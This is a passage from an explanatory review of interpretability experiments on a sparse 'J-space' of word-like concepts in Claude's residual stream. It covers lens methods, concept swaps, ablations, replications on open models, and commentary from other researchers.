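In the naming test, the researchers scaled all changes to the same length. A part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so scaling made it almost four times longer relative to the remainder than it naturally is. The 59% and 5% therefore compare the effects of equally large changes and do not show how much each part contributes during normal processing. A related experiment reduces this concern. The researchers added a concept to the stream while the model read a question about whether someone had planted a thought in it. Adding the J-space part led the model to report the concept nearly as often as adding the pure lens vectors did, while adding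 the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

For the last column of the table, the researchers kept the concept's lens coordinates at their original values at every layer. This almost guarantees a result near zero on the naming test. Lens vectors in the last layers nearly coincide with the vectors that score the tokens, so fixing the coordinates prevents a word's score from rising. The drop from 28% to 6% on two-step questions is more informative, because the fixed concept is not the word the model has to output. This drop suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

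Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts at different depths to test whether the lens vector for "spider" contains some "eight", which would let the swap change the answer directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to fit China. But in a larger test with 16 types of question, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words at normal strength. Failures were most common where the original concept's lens vector was weak, so the model may represent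 small numbers in some other way.

### What ablation spares and impairs

Swaps test one concept at a time, so to test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens vectors at each token position and removed the residual stream's component along each. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply delete the next word. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

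Even the heavy ablation barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, judgments of grammar, and finding an answer in a given passage. Next-token predictions changed much less on ordinary text than on two-step questions, where accuracy fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies, sonnets and short factual answers fell well below that of an unablated Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, which fits the idea that written steps replace some of the unspoken ones.

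Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic and flexible processing, but the tasks also differ in the output they require. In most of the spared tasks, the model chooses an option or copies from a text, whereas in most of the impaired ones it must produce new words. Lens vectors represent words the model may say much later as well as the next one, so removing them could disrupt the production of answers without affecting reasoning. This would account for the contrast between multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. However, the ablated model still writes fluently, so a general failure to produce words cannot be the whole explanation.

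Two smaller experiments compare tasks that depend on the same information. In the first, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to direct questions in nearly every trial and had almost no effect on the continuations. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all these conditions, so its appearance does not prove that the model is using it.

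The second experiment was about line length. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed its answer. The model must have had some record of the length in both cases, but the length appeared in the J-space only when the model had to state it.

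These comparisons are stronger evidence for a special role than the broad ablation, because the underlying information stays the same. But they come from only eight and eleven passages, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which new tasks will depend on the J-space.

### Are the concepts really words?

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only find concepts that correspond to tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, and the lens shows only the fragment "black". A spatial or visual concept would appear as loosely related words or not at all. Because the lens can only return tokens, its output is no evidence that the model's working concepts are word-like, and that evidence has to come from the swaps and ablations.

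Gurnee and colleagues respond to the narrower problem with a second method, the template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that lead up to it without using it. The average stream vector at the end of these passages, $\mu_w$, then gives the direction

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is the standard linear direction for telling contexts that lead to $w$ from contexts that do not. If stream vectors were Gaussian and alone determined the probability of $w$, the direction would equal the average effect of the stream on that probability, which is close to what the Jacobian lens measures. Neither assumption holds exactly.

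On two-step questions, the Jacobian lens performed much worse as the intermediate concept took more tokens, while the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens. When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed its answer from Russian to German. A concept therefore doesn't have to be a single token. But the template lens relies on correlations instead of measured effects, and it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers where the Jacobian lens shows the intermediate step.

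A third method, the oracle lens, uses a trained model to propose whole phrases. In Haiku 4.5, combinations of these phrases explained 31% of the variance after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight. The rescaling makes this figure hard to compare with the 10% for lens vectors, and even without it, a method that can choose among all possible phrases should explain more. The higher figure may mean that the J-space extends beyond single tokens, but it could also come from the larger dictionary alone.

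### The other 90%

Most of the variance lies outside the J-space, which is the largest gap in the case for a sparse code. However, *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer published on Hugging Face, points out that a share of variance does not measure information. The first principal component in models with massive activations is an extreme example. A component with less than 10% of the variance could therefore still hold much of what matters for a particular kind of task.

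Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine what lies outside the J-space. They multiplied each feature direction by $W_U J_\ell$ and checked whether a few tokens scored far above the others. Excluding features that mostly promote the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary passed this test at any layer. The features that failed were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. On this evidence, the J-space is a small, nameable part of a larger code, which could also be sparse. The estimate of roughly 200 active features in Gemma 2 2B is high enough to include 25 active lens vectors, but the models differ and lens vectors may not match autoencoder features one to one.

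The parts of the vector inside and outside the J-space can also change separately. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens, while a measure of Python code taken from the rest of the vector barely moved. By contrast, real sentences in the past tense strongly raised a measure of tense outside the J-space but left the word "past" far down the lens's list. A property can therefore be present, and even guide the next word, without its name being active in the J-space.

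The model's weights also provide evidence that the J-space is important. Within the band, the next layer's MLP amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplifies the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. Part of this probably follows from how lens vectors are defined, since the average Jacobian includes the effect of the next MLP and so favours directions that this MLP amplifies. The swaps are better evidence because they test the effect on the model's answers.

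### Open models and outside assessments

Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the main experiments on the same models. Anthropic has released the code, and the website Neuronpedia offers the Jacobian lens for several open models. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in the invited commentaries that he and his colleagues replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He had already suspected that a space holding intermediate results existed, and he finds the evidence for it convincing. He considers the Jacobian lens better than the logit lens at reading this space, though both work.

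*J-Space* applies both lenses to a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, and body parts such as "legs" in later layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. This shows that the Jacobian lens can find an unspoken concept in a small open model, but one prompt without a swap does not show that the model uses the concept or that only a few lens vectors are active. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and leave open whether smaller ones have an equally developed J-space.

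Dehaene and Naccache judge the J-space by the theory that inspired the study, that the brain has a small shared workspace that many specialized systems can read. They see close parallels, but think that Gurnee and colleagues have not fully shown that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way and compete for room. The experiment with mixed country names, added after their first draft, partly answers this objection. In another added test, the model held two unrelated concepts at once with little interference, but a concept and an arithmetic result rarely appeared at the same token, so the limit may depend on the task as well as the number of active directions. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, also remain unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves subjective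 experience.
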